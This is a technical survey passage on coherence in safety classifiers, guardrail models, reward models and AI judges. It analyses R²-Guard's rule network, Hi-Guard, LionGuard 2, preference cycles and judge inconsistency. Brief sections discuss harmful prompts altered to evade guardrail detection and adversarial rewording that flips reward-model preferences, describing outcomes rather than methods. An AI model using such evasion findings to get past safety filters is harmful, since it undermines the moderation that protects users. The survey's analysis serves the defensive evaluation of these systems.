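When a classifier decides some categories itself and passes others to a person, its deferrals must be coherent as well as its labels. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Learning to Defer for Medical Imaging* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studies this for X-ray and other medical images, where the system can mark each finding as present or absent, or defer it to a clinician. If the system defers a parent finding, it may still rule out a child but may not declare one present. Applied to moderation, this scheme makes three combinations incoherent.

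| Decision on hate | Decision on threatening hate | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| absent | present | a threat can't be hateful without being hate |
| sent to a reviewer | present | the system has already answered the reviewer's question |
| absent | sent to a reviewer | the absence of hate already settles the answer |

Perfect probabilities don't prevent the last two. Suppose the system either decides each category itself or sends it to a reviewer, whichever is more likely to be right. It is 90% sure that a message is hate, and reviewers judge hate correctly 95% of the time, so it sends that question to a reviewer. It is 85% sure that the message is threatening hate, and reviewers get that right only 80% of the time, so it decides "present" itself. Each choice is best on its own, but the reviewer now has to decide whether the message is hate, which the system already settled by marking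 threatening hate as present.

When Strong and colleagues let a system make these choices separately for each finding, the incoherence rate ranged from 5.0% to 12.4% across four datasets. Hardly any of this incoherence was the plain contradiction in the first row. The losses they tried for making labels respect the hierarchy didn't solve the problem, because those losses don't control which decisions the system hands over.

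Choosing the most probable combination from among the coherent ones reduced the rate of incoherent cases to zero without retraining. Accuracy barely changed on three of the datasets and improved slightly on the fourth. The method is fast, since its running time grows linearly with the number of categories, but it works only when the hierarchy is a tree. A second method, which trains the system with the handover rules built in, was at least as accurate, and its fast version left at most 0.9% of cases incoherent.

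In moderation, the problem arises only when the classifier decides some of a message's categories and a reviewer decides the rest. A simpler solution is to have the reviewer decide every category for that message, though this gives each reviewer more work.

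## Guardrail models that use relations among harm categories

Some guardrail models use the relations among harm categories, mostly to improve the overall verdict. Kang and Li (2024) took the most explicit approach in *R²-Guard*, writing the relations as logical rules and combining them with scores from existing classifiers. Other developers build the relations into the format of the model's written answer, which prevents some contradictions but hides others.

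### How R²-Guard combines scores and rules

R²-Guard computes its verdict in four steps:

1. Existing classifiers, such as OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard, score the text for each harm category. The text also gets a starting score for "unsafe".
2. The guardrail goes through every combination of true and false labels and computes how probable each would be if the labels were independent.
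3. It multiplies that probability by e^w for every rule the combination obeys, where w is the rule's weight.
4. It adds up the results for the combinations in which "unsafe" is true and divides by the total for all combinations.

This is a Markov logic network, a model in which breaking a rule makes a combination less likely but not impossible. If F is the result of step 3, then

F(combination) = (product of p for each true label and 1 − p for each false label) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules obeyed)

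P(unsafe | x) = sum of F where "unsafe" is true / sum of F over all combinations.

Kang and Li (2025) list 52 rules in the published version of their paper. They call a rule direct if it links a category to "unsafe" and indirect if it links two categories.

| Rule | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 35 | hate implies unsafe |
| Indirect, child implies parent | 8 | self-harm/intent implies self-harm |
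| Indirect, looser implication | 7 | criminal planning implies violence |
| Indirect, exclusion | 2 | self-harm/intent implies not self-harm/instructions |

Some of these rules are false if taken literally. People can plan tax fraud without violence, and a text can express an intent to self-harm while also giving instructions. A finite weight makes such a rule a tendency rather than a strict requirement.

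### One rule worked by hand

The earlier example for the semantic probabilistic layer had a parent category at 0.4 and a child category at 0.7. Under the single rule "child implies parent", only one of the four combinations is invalid, the one where the child is true and the parent is false.

| Combination | Probability before the rule | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 0.28 | e^w |
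| Parent only | 0.12 | e^w |
| Child only | 0.42 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.18 | e^w |

At a weight of 0.5, e^w is 1.65 and the four results add up to 1.376. The parent's new score is (0.28 + 0.12) × 1.65 / 1.376 = 0.48, and the child's is (0.28 × 1.65 + 0.42) / 1.376 = 0.64. The gap has narrowed, but the scores are still incoherent.

| Weight | Parent's new score | Child's new score | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
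| 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.64 | no |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.53 | yes |
| unbreakable | 0.69 | 0.48 | yes |

The last row matches the semantic probabilistic layer's result.

The scores become coherent once "parent only" is at least as probable as "child only", which here means 0.12 × e^w ≥ 0.42, or w ≥ 1.25. For a child's score c and a parent's score p, the general condition is

w ≥ ln(c / (1 − c)) − ln(p / (1 − p)).

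Any finite weight corrects violations only up to a certain size. The weights Kang and Li learned averaged 5.57, and a weight of that size would by itself correct even a violation in which the parent category scores 0.01 and the child 0.70.

R²-Guard doesn't return these corrected category scores, however. Its only output is the probability of "unsafe", so an operator who also uses the category scores still has the original contradictions. The paper's own illustration contains one. A text about a woman who wants to hurt herself scores 0.32 for self-harm and 0.42 for self-harm/intent, and the network's contribution is to raise "unsafe" from 0.48 to 0.63. (This is also the pair whose nesting is most doubtful.)

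### What the rules do to the overall score

Direct rules can raise the "unsafe" score but never lower it, because only a combination in which "unsafe" is false can break them. Suppose the starting score is 0.5, the parent and child are still at 0.4 and 0.7, and all rules are unbreakable. If the text is safe, both categories must be false, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The overall score is therefore

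0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18) = 0.85.

Adding the child-parent rule lowers it again. The rule removes "child only", a combination that counted towards "unsafe", so the score becomes

(0.5 × 0.58) / (0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.18) = 0.76.

The child-parent rule helps because the direct rules count a parent and its child as two independent reasons to call a text unsafe. Suppose the parent has probability 0.3 and the child 0.2, which is a coherent pair. The true probability that neither applies is 0.7, since a text outside the parent is also outside the child. Treating them as independent gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Adding the child-parent rule raises this to 0.65, which removes most of the double counting.

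Kang and Li also had to keep the computation manageable, because 35 categories and "unsafe" have 2³⁶ combinations, or about 69 billion. Their faster version, a probabilistic circuit, groups the categories according to which rules connect them. It then runs a small Markov network on each group in turn, always including "unsafe". Five groups of seven categories would need only 5 × 2⁸ = 1,280 combinations. Rules linking categories in different groups have no effect in this version. In the tests, the faster version had the same average accuracy as the slower one and cut the time for applying the rules from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds per text.

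The weights can be learned from real labelled texts or from simulated scores. For the simulation, Kang and Li drew category scores at random and labelled an example unsafe if any score exceeded 0.5. They discarded every example in which a child category scored above 0.5 and its parent scored below it. The simulated training data therefore contained no decision violations, although real classifiers produce them.

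### Did the child-parent rules help?

In the 2024 version of the paper, R²-Guard had an average AUPRC of 0.869 across six safety datasets, compared with 0.816 for an ensemble that took the highest category score from the same classifiers. In the published version, which uses more classifiers, R²-Guard scored 0.882 and the ensemble 0.833. The published version also tests the network with only some of the rules.

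| Rules | Average AUPRC | AUPRC on TwinSafety |
|---|---|---|
| None (highest category score) | 0.833 | 0.642 |
| Direct only | 0.841 | 0.661 |
| Indirect only | 0.436 | 0.534 |
| Both | 0.882 | 0.780 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding the indirect rules, but nearly half of that gain comes from TwinSafety alone, Kang and Li's own benchmark, which pairs safe and unsafe prompts with almost the same wording. On the other five datasets, the indirect rules added between 0.012 and 0.033.

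The paper does not test the child-parent rules separately, since its 17 indirect rules also include looser implications and exclusions. The closest test used only OpenAI's scores, with six child-parent rules and one exclusion as the indirect rules. AUPRC rose from 0.870 to 0.907, but that gain includes the effect of the direct rules. A run with the direct rules and only the eight child-parent rules would show how much the child-parent rules add.

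The "indirect only" row is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Without direct rules, nothing connects the categories to "unsafe", so the network should return the starting score unchanged, just as it should when every weight is zero. Yet on OpenAI's dataset the paper reports an AUPRC of 0.275 for indirect rules only and 0.854 for zero weights. The code must do something the formula doesn't describe, so deductions from the formula, including the ones above, may not hold exactly for the tested system.

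### Detection under attack

Kang and Li also tested harmful prompts altered to evade detection. Averaged over six kinds of alteration, R²-Guard flagged 98.7% of the prompts and the ensemble flagged 74.7%. They attribute the difference to R²-Guard's rules, arguing that an attacker must both lower the "unsafe" score and keep the category scores consistent with each other.

The test alone can't support that explanation, because it contained only harmful prompts and used a fixed threshold of 0.5. A guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%. R²-Guard flagged all of the unaltered prompts, while the ensemble flagged 88.3%, so about half of the 24-point gap existed without any attack.

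A general rise in scores could explain much of the rest. If a text has a starting score of 0.40 and scores only 0.02 in each of 35 categories, unbreakable direct rules would raise its overall score to 0.57, past the threshold. They would do the same for a harmless text with those scores. A general rise can't explain the better AUPRC, which depends only on how the scores rank the texts, but Kang and Li measured AUPRC on unaltered prompts. A fairer test would compare detection after setting each guardrail's threshold to give the same rate of false alarms on harmless prompts, including altered ones.

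The formula also gives little support to the explanation, since no rule treats a contradiction as a warning sign. The child-parent rule can even make the guardrail's overall score easier to lower. If the starting score is 0.5, the child is at 0.7, and an attack lowers the parent from 0.8 to 0.4, the overall score falls from 0.93 to 0.76 with the rule, but only from 0.94 to 0.85 without it.

A smaller problem is that R²-Guard's advantage shrank for two methods that reword the whole prompt, to 58% against 56% and 38% against 28%. Kang and Li point out that rewording can make a prompt less harmful, for instance by turning a gun into a water gun. Another is that the baseline looks out of date. The published ensemble includes scores from NVIDIA's Aegis models, so it should catch everything they catch, but the paper reports 83.3% for one Aegis model alone and 74.7% for the ensemble. The figures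 for R²-Guard and the ensemble are identical to those from 2024, so they probably predate the addition of Aegis.

### Guardrails that write out their answer

Llama Guard first writes "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the violated categories only after "unsafe". As long as the model keeps to this format, it can't call a text safe and also list a violation. Under the same format, the probability of listing a category can't exceed the probability of "unsafe", because it equals that probability multiplied by a conditional probability, as in the product repair.

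The format doesn't make the first word more accurate. If Llama Guard wrongly outputs "safe", the answer ends there, and the operator can't tell whether the model would have assigned a harm category. A classifier with separate scores might have flagged threatening hate but not "unsafe", and the operator could have seen the contradiction.

Hi-Guard, a system for the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, splits the two questions between two models. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal Moderation via Policy-Aligned Reasoning and Hierarchical Labeling*, describe how a model with 2 billion parameters first sorts posts into "safe" and "risky". A 7-billion-parameter model then examines the risky ones. It writes out its reasoning, followed by either "No Risk" or a path through four levels, such as:

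Minor → Inappropriate Behavior Involving Minors → Delinquent Social Atmosphere → Underage Drinking.

An answer in this form always names a behaviour's ancestors along with the behaviour. The model could still put a behaviour under the wrong parent, because it writes the path as ordinary text. Li and colleagues say this "almost never" happens and credit the prompt, which lists the valid options, but they give no count. Software that allowed the model to write only valid paths would prevent such errors. The format also allows just one path per post, so a post that breaks two unrelated rules gets only one label.

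The training reward is meant to teach the model to separate easily confused categories, and has little to do with coherence. At each level, a correct label earns 1 point, an unrelated one earns 0, and a sibling of the correct label loses 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, depending on the depth. The reward is the average over the four levels, plus 1 for following the format. A path that is right until the last level therefore earns (1 + 1 + 1 − 8)/4 + 1 = −0.25, less than the 0 for an unreadable answer.

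| Version of Hi-Guard (all three include the filter and written rules) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest label only | 55.9% | 78.7% |
| Full four-level path | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Full path and sibling penalty | 59.3% | 80.5% |

Writing the full path reduced false alarms but slightly increased misses, and the sibling penalty more than offset that increase. These results are averages over risky categories that the model had seen in training. On unseen categories, the final version's recall was only 59.4%.

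Coherence is weakest at the filter. Suppose the small model gives a post a 30% chance of being risky and passes it as safe, but the larger model would have given it a 90% chance of involving underage drinking. The child category (underage drinking) would then score 0.6 higher than its parent (risky), but this goes undetected because the larger model never runs. In effect, the filter applies the min repair, in which a "no" for the parent overrides a "yes" for the child.

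Li and colleagues don't report how many risky posts the filter discards. The whole system has an average recall of 80.5%, so the filter discards at most 19.5% of them on average. A version with no filter had a recall of 79.4%, so the filter probably does little harm to recall overall. The small model could still miss most posts in a rare category without changing the average much. In a ten-day trial on live traffic, Hi-Guard cut the share of content sent to human reviewers to 0.24%, so reviewers are unlikely to catch many of the filter's mistakes. Running the larger model on a random sample of the posts that the filter discards would show how often the two disagree.

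### LionGuard 2's severity levels

LionGuard 2 is a small safety classifier that the Singapore government uses in its own systems. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025, *LionGuard 2*) gave four of its six categories two severity levels. For hateful content, level 1 is discriminatory statements and level 2 is hate speech. The classifier estimates p₁, the probability that severity is at least 1, and p₂, the probability that it is at least 2. Any text with severity of at least 2 also has severity of at least 1, and the paper states the constraint p₂ ≤ p₁.

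But the paper describes no mechanism that keeps p₂, the probability of level 2, from exceeding p₁, the probability of level 1. The network produces two numbers, and a sigmoid function converts each to a probability separately. If the numbers are 0.2 for level 1 and 0.9 for level 2, then p₁ is 0.55 and p₂ is 0.71. The training loss treats the outputs as separate yes-or-no questions, with no penalty for putting them in the wrong order. The model's published code, *lionguard2.py*, also lists "hateful_l1" and "hateful_l2" as separate outputs. A developer could enforce the order by treating the second output as the probability of level 2 given level 1 and retraining the model. With the numbers above, p₂ would then be 0.55 × 0.71 = 0.39.

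Tan and colleagues report how often LionGuard 2's overall "unsafe" output disagrees with its categories, though not how often p₂ exceeds p₁. Such violation rates are rarely published for safety classifiers. In 0.70% of 43,075 test samples, or about 300, LionGuard 2 flagged a category but not "unsafe". In another 4.19%, it flagged "unsafe" but no category.

Only the 0.70% are decision violations. An "unsafe" flag without a category flag can be coherent, for example if three categories each have a probability of 0.3. The paper calls the mismatch conservative and says that "no harmful text escapes moderation". This claim is too strong, because a service that checks only the "unsafe" flag would let through all 300 or so samples in the 0.70%, some of which may well be harmful.

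Using the highest category score as the overall score would remove the contradictions. Tan and colleagues kept the separate output because it improved accuracy and many developers want a single flag. They could keep it and still avoid the contradictions by flagging a text if either the "unsafe" output or any category score reaches its threshold.

### Adding a rule to a written policy

Some guardrails receive their policy as input with each request. One of them, inclusionAI's *SingGuard 2b*, "judges only against those rules", according to its documentation. If such a model gives only one verdict, an auditor has no category scores to compare, but can compare verdicts under different policies.

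If policy B prohibits everything in policy A plus one more category, then any text that violates A also violates B. Adding the category should therefore never lower the probability of "unsafe":

P(unsafe | x, A) ≤ P(unsafe | x, B).

Suppose a guardrail gives a threatening message a harm score of 0.62 under a policy that prohibits violence, but 0.48 when the policy also prohibits financial advice. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail blocks the message under the first policy and allows it under the second, even though both prohibit violence.

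The same test works for a parent category and its child. The auditor runs each text once under a policy that prohibits only threatening hate and once under a policy that prohibits all hate. The text's score under the broader policy should never be lower than its score under the narrower one.

The added category must only prohibit more content, without introducing exceptions or redefining terms. "Medical advice, except in emergencies" or a new definition of violence could reasonably change how a model reads the other rules. The auditor also needs to estimate how much the score changes for irrelevant reasons, for example by listing the same categories in a different order. If reordering changes the score as much as adding a category does, the problem is general instability. If the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, repeated runs can give different answers, so the auditor should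 average several.

According to its formula, R²-Guard could fail this test. With "unsafe" at 0.5, a single child category at 0.7 and an unbreakable direct rule, the overall score is 0.77. Adding the parent category with a score of 0.1, its direct rule and the child-parent rule lowers the overall score to 0.58, although the policy now prohibits more. The score falls because the low parent score, through the child-parent rule, reduces the probability that the network assigns to the child category.

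No published study appears to have tested whether a longer policy ever makes a guardrail rate a prohibited text as safer. The available experiments test only whether guardrails can use new policy text at all. Kang and Li added four categories one at a time without retraining, and report that R²-Guard detected each new category well once it had the matching classifier and rules. Li and colleagues gave a single-stage version of their model written definitions of each category and tested it on categories absent from training. Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 73.8%, but recall rose only from 52.8% to 53.7%. The definitions seem to have helped the model recognise permitted text more than prohibited text.

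### Verdicts that contradict the reasoning

A guardrail model that reasons before giving a verdict can still contradict its reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that identify a harm in their reasoning and then answer "safe", and models that answer "unsafe" after reasoning that gives no grounds for it. This can happen because the model generates the verdict as more text, and nothing forces the verdict to follow from the reasoning.

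The contradiction doesn't show which part is wrong. In one of Hi-Guard's published examples, the model wrote that it was "unclear whether any actual risk factors are present" in a post of studio photographs of children, but then returned a specific violation, which matched the human label.

Wang and colleagues tried to fix the problem through training. They gave a teacher model the policy, a text and the correct verdict, and had it write the reasoning. An automated judge scored whether the reasoning applied the policy correctly and whether the verdict followed from it. They trained the guardrail on the high-scoring examples. In a second stage, they identified the attention heads (components of the network) most involved in reasoning and those most involved in verdicts, and trained the model to preserve the relationship between the two sets' activity found in consistent examples.

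For the 7-billion-parameter version, average F1 on harmful prompts rose from 69.9 to 81.6, and the judge's average score rose from 8.02 to 9.39. The paper plots the rates of both kinds of contradiction and reports that both fell. The judge's score measures contradiction less directly, because misreading the policy lowers the score even when the verdict follows from the reasoning.

Texts with lower consistency scores also had lower F1. A difficult text could lead to both muddled reasoning and a wrong verdict, so this correlation doesn't show that inconsistency causes errors. The most consistent model was also not the most accurate. When Wang and colleagues replaced their second stage with a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the consistency score on prompts was higher (9.65 against 9.36) but F1 was lower (80.7 against 81.6). The consistency gap may be noise,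 because the paper reports consistency scores of 8.02 and 8.39 for the same untrained model in two different comparisons.

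## Coherence in reward models and AI judges

A safety classifier contradicts itself when two of its scores for one text can't both be right. A reward model usually returns no category scores, so it contradicts itself across responses, when it judges several answers to the same prompt in ways that can't all be right. The same applies to an AI judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses. Developers use AI judges to evaluate other models and to supply the reward that trains them.

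### What a single score rules out

Most reward models read a prompt with one response and return one number, r. Developers usually train them with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two such numbers into the probability that people prefer one response to the other:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(Y) − r(X))).

Reward models that give each response a single numerical score can't produce a preference cycle (X beats Y, Y beats Z, Z beats X), because numbers are ordered. A model that compares two responses at a time can produce one, and its preference may also change when the two responses swap places.

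| Requirement | One score per response | Comparison of two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order doesn't change the winner | guaranteed | can fail |
| No cycles | guaranteed | can fail |
| Rewording that keeps the meaning doesn't change the winner | can fail | can fail |

The guarantees assume fixed scores. An AI judge that writes out a grade may write a different one on the next run.

The Bradley–Terry model constrains the strength of preferences as well as their direction. If people prefer X to Y 70% of the time and Y to Z 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer X to Z 84% of the time. A weaker requirement, strong stochastic transitivity, is that the rate for X over Z must be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates, which here is 70%. A rate of 60% would violate both requirements without creating a cycle, because people would still prefer X to Z more often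 than not.

### Preferences that no reward function fits

Under the loosest useful definition, a reward function fits a group's preferences if, for any two responses, it gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that when there are no ties, such a function exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. The argument above shows that a cycle rules out such a function. Conversely, preferences without cycles or ties form a ranking, so each response's score can be the number of responses it beats.

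A group can have a cycle even if each of its members is perfectly consistent.

| Share of people | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | X | Y | Z |
| One third | Y | Z | X |
| One third | Z | X | Y |

Suppose two thirds of a group prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Any reward function will contradict at least one of the three majorities.

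An auditor looking for cycles only needs to check sets of three, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W. Then W, X and Y form a cycle if Y beats W, and W, Y and Z form one if W beats Y.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if at least three people rank the responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The result still holds if some responses are more popular than others, within fixed limits. A cycle becomes likely because the number of triples grows so quickly, and a reward function could still agree with the majority on most pairs. With three people ranking at random, any given triple has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, so ten responses, which contain 120 triples, would produce six or seven cycles on average.

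Their proof assumes that individuals never have cyclic preferences. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), notes that people's preferences can cycle when different attributes decide different comparisons. Suppose someone prefers the more accurate of two answers, but prefers the shorter one when the two are about equally accurate. Answer Y is slightly less accurate and much shorter than X, and Z is slightly less accurate and much shorter than Y. This person will prefer Y to X and Z to Y, but X to Z, because X and Z are too far apart in accuracy for length to decide.

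### How often AI judges produce cycles

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (*LFQA-HP-1M*, 2026) asked three language models which of two long answers to a question people would prefer. They ran each comparison three times per model and took the majority verdict, then checked sets of three answers for cycles.

| Judge | Agreement with human preferences | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 4.7% |
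| Llama-4-Scout | 68.4% | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 68.3% | 15.3% |

They treated a triple as untestable if one answer won the first two comparisons, since the third can't complete a cycle. A judge that picked winners at random would produce a cycle in at least a third of the remaining triples, so all three models did much better than chance. The differences between the models are harder to assess because the section on transitivity gives the rates but not the number of triples. At face value, Gemini produced cycles three times as often as GPT-4o but agreed with people almost as often.

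Judges are less consistent when the answers they compare are close in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models six answers to each of 650 questions and had them compare every pair in both orders. In one version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the other, a single model wrote all six, so they were closer in quality. The judges were about three times as inconsistent on the second version, which is closer to how developers use judges in training, where one model produces all the candidates. Even the best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer among the strongest models, failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

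Many of these failures involve only two answers. In a separate check on 1,120 pairs, swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama3-8B. The study's broader measure is the smallest number of verdicts that must change to produce a valid ranking, with ties allowed. For human judges on complex tasks, it was 6.5 of the 30 verdicts per question (15 pairs, each judged in both orders), and 33% of pairs had verdicts that depended on the order. Each of these order-dependent pairs, about 5 per question, needs at least one change. If both figures describe the same questions, contradictions between different pairs account for at most about 1.5 of the 6.5 changes.

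Feng and colleagues found that asking a judge to write its own criteria before comparing answers reduced order dependence by 16% and the broader measure by 11%. Panels of judges helped by up to 15%, and deeper reasoning helped only slightly. More consistent judges also tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 between the consistency measures and two established benchmarks. This is compatible with the results for GPT-4o and Gemini, since a correlation across 13 models of widely varying ability is a weak guide to how two models with nearly equal accuracy will compare.

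### When scores and comparisons disagree

An AI judge that can both grade and compare responses can also contradict itself between the two tasks, for example by giving X a 4 and Y a 3, then preferring Y in a direct comparison. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this on 10,800 pairs of responses, using grades from 1 to 5. They ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. They also counted how many sets of five responses contained at least one violation of transitivity.

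| Judge | Grades conflict with comparisons | With TrustJudge | Sets of five with a breach | With TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

These rates include many cases that people wouldn't call contradictions. If two responses both get a 4 and one wins the comparison, the study counts a conflict, although the judge may have rounded two different assessments to the same grade. With five equally common grades, two responses picked at random would share a grade a fifth of the time. But rounding can't explain all the conflicts, because GPT-4o's conflict rate fell only to 24% when the judges used a 100-point scale.

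Ties also cause most of the transitivity violations. Usually, X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but X beats Z. A sensible judge could do this. If the true qualities of X, Y and Z are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, and the judge calls any difference below 0.07 a tie, it will call the two differences of 0.05 ties but correctly prefer X to Z, which differ by 0.10.

Using sets of five raises the figures further, because each set contains ten triples. If breaches were independent, GPT-4o's 24.3% would correspond to about 3% of triples. That is much closer to its 4.7% in *LFQA-HP-1M*, although the two studies define breaches differently.

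Wang and colleagues propose a correction called TrustJudge, which uses the probabilities behind the judge's answer. For grades, it averages the scores on a 100-point scale, weighting each by how likely the judge was to give it. For comparisons, it adds the judge's probabilities of a win, loss or tie across both orders of presenting the answers and picks the most likely result. This reduces contradictions but does not eliminate them. It also raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reference verdicts from 78.7% to 81.5%. However, the study counts a tie as wrong whenever the reference names a winner, so breaking ties can raise this figure without improving the judgement.

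In this study, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason had a conflict rate of 59%, twice that of the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. The comparison involves just one pair of small models, so it doesn't refute the slight benefit from reasoning that Feng and colleagues found.

### One noisy ranking, or several

Developers often treat cycles as noise around a single underlying ranking. If so, asking the same question many times and averaging the answers should reveal the ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared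 every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

The test used strong stochastic transitivity, which holds for any single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise. For each triple, the team measured how far the observed preference fell short of the minimum that this condition requires. They then fitted the best single noisy ranking and simulated 1,000 datasets from it to see how large a shortfall chance could produce. The real shortfall was significantly larger than in the simulations in nearly every case. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

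The excess remained when the team held the wording and order fixed, but its size varied widely. The median excess was 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With so many repeated comparisons, even a tiny departure from a single ranking can be statistically significant.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model mixes several internally consistent rankings, much as the group above mixed three. In most cases, a mixture predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, two of its rankings placed Denver third, while the dominant one placed it 41st. Triples of cities that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity more than twice as often as average.

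Some of the incoherence must have a cause other than the mixture, such as errors that depend on the particular pair. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the fitted model put practically all its weight on one ranking, yet the median excess shortfall was still almost 8 points, which a single ranking with independent noise can't produce. The study didn't ask models to judge chatbot responses, so its figures can't serve as violation rates for reward models.

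### Rewording a response

A reward model that gives each response a single score can still produce contradictory preferences if the score depends on wording. Suppose it scores response X at 2.0 and response Y at 1.5, but scores a paraphrase of X at 1.2 and a paraphrase of Y at 1.6. The four texts have a consistent ranking, but X ranks above Y in the original wording and below it when both are paraphrased.

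*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measures how often rewording text without changing its meaning can flip a reward model's preference. The method identifies the words that most affect the model's scores and has GPT-4o reword them. It repeats this until the preference flips or it reaches 15 attempts. The tests used only pairs of responses from Anthropic's harmlessness data that the model had originally ranked correctly.

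| Reward model | Initial accuracy | Correct preferences flipped by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% |

This search rewrites both responses specifically to reverse the verdict, so ordinary rewording would flip far fewer preferences. Some rewrites also change the tone. In one published example, "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down" became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", and a reader could reasonably like the second version less.

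Beaver-7B's near-chance accuracy on harmlessness data gives little evidence about safety training, although the paper calls the model safety-trained. Beaver-7B is a reward model from Safe RLHF, which uses separate models to score helpfulness and harm. It scores helpfulness, so this result is expected. The paper did not test the model that scores harm.

### A harm score with a meaningful zero

That second model is the closest counterpart to a harm category among reward models. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, call it a cost model. It gives each response a cost, C, which should be positive if the response is unsafe and negative if it is safe. Human labellers judge which of two responses is more harmful and label each one safe or unsafe. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 harm categories, the same rule that links a classifier's "unsafe" label to its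 harm categories.

Let H be the response that labellers found more harmful and L the other. Let s be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the loss for the pair is

−ln σ(C(H) − C(L)) − ln σ(s(H) × C(H)) − ln σ(s(L) × C(L)).

The first term trains the model to order the costs, and the other two train it to give each cost the right sign. Without those two terms, zero would have no meaning, because adding 10 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged. The signs also put costs for different prompts on the same scale, at least around zero.

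The model uses one number, the cost, both to classify responses as safe or unsafe and to rank them by harm. A positive cost is always higher than a negative one, so the model can't classify response X as unsafe and response Y as safe while ranking Y as more harmful.

Human labels don't have this guarantee. Suppose a labeller marks X safe and Y unsafe but says X is more harmful. The sign terms push X's cost below zero and Y's above it, while the comparison term pushes X's cost up and Y's down. On this pair alone, the loss is lowest when both costs are exactly zero, so the contradiction moves both responses to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Developers could find such pairs before training by checking the safety labels against the harm comparisons.

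### Rules and rubrics

The problem of nested labels recurs in reward models that use OpenAI's rule-based rewards. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a language model estimates whether simple propositions about a response are true, such as that it refuses or sounds judgemental. The method adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model. The team fitted the weights so that better responses would get higher totals than worse ones.

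The total is a single number, so it can't produce cycles, but it can hide contradictions between the probabilities the grader gives to the propositions behind it. Suppose the grader gives "apologises for refusing" a probability of 0.6 and "refuses", which it entails, only 0.3. If their weights are 1 and 2, the response earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2. The min repair would lower the apology to 0.3 and the total to 0.9, while the max repair would raise the refusal to 0.6 and the total to 1.8.

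The same thing can happen with rubrics, which are lists of criteria worth points. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 3 points for telling the user to seek medical care and 5 for telling them to seek emergency care now. The second criterion entails the first, so a response that meets it should earn 8 points. If the grader marks only the second as met, the response earns 5, which is a decision violation. An auditor could count these violations with a list of which criteria entail others.

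There appears to be no published count of coherence violations in rubric scoring. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from Jahan and colleagues, who scored answers on nine criteria and fitted weights to predict which answer people preferred. Completeness, meaning that the answer addresses everything the question asks, got a weight of 0.41. Relevance, meaning that it directly addresses the question, got −0.31. A complete answer should normally be relevant too, yet the two weights have opposite signs. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers may score well on relevance but put people off. Alternatively, the two criteria may overlap so much that the fitting procedure couldn't separate their effects. Neither explanation requires the grader's scores to contradict each other, so the weights aren't evidence of violations.

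### Should a preference model have to be transitive?

If preferences follow a reward function, forcing the model to be transitive makes better use of the data, because every comparison that involves X is evidence about X's score, and so about how X would compare with any other response. A model that learns each pair separately can't share evidence across pairs.

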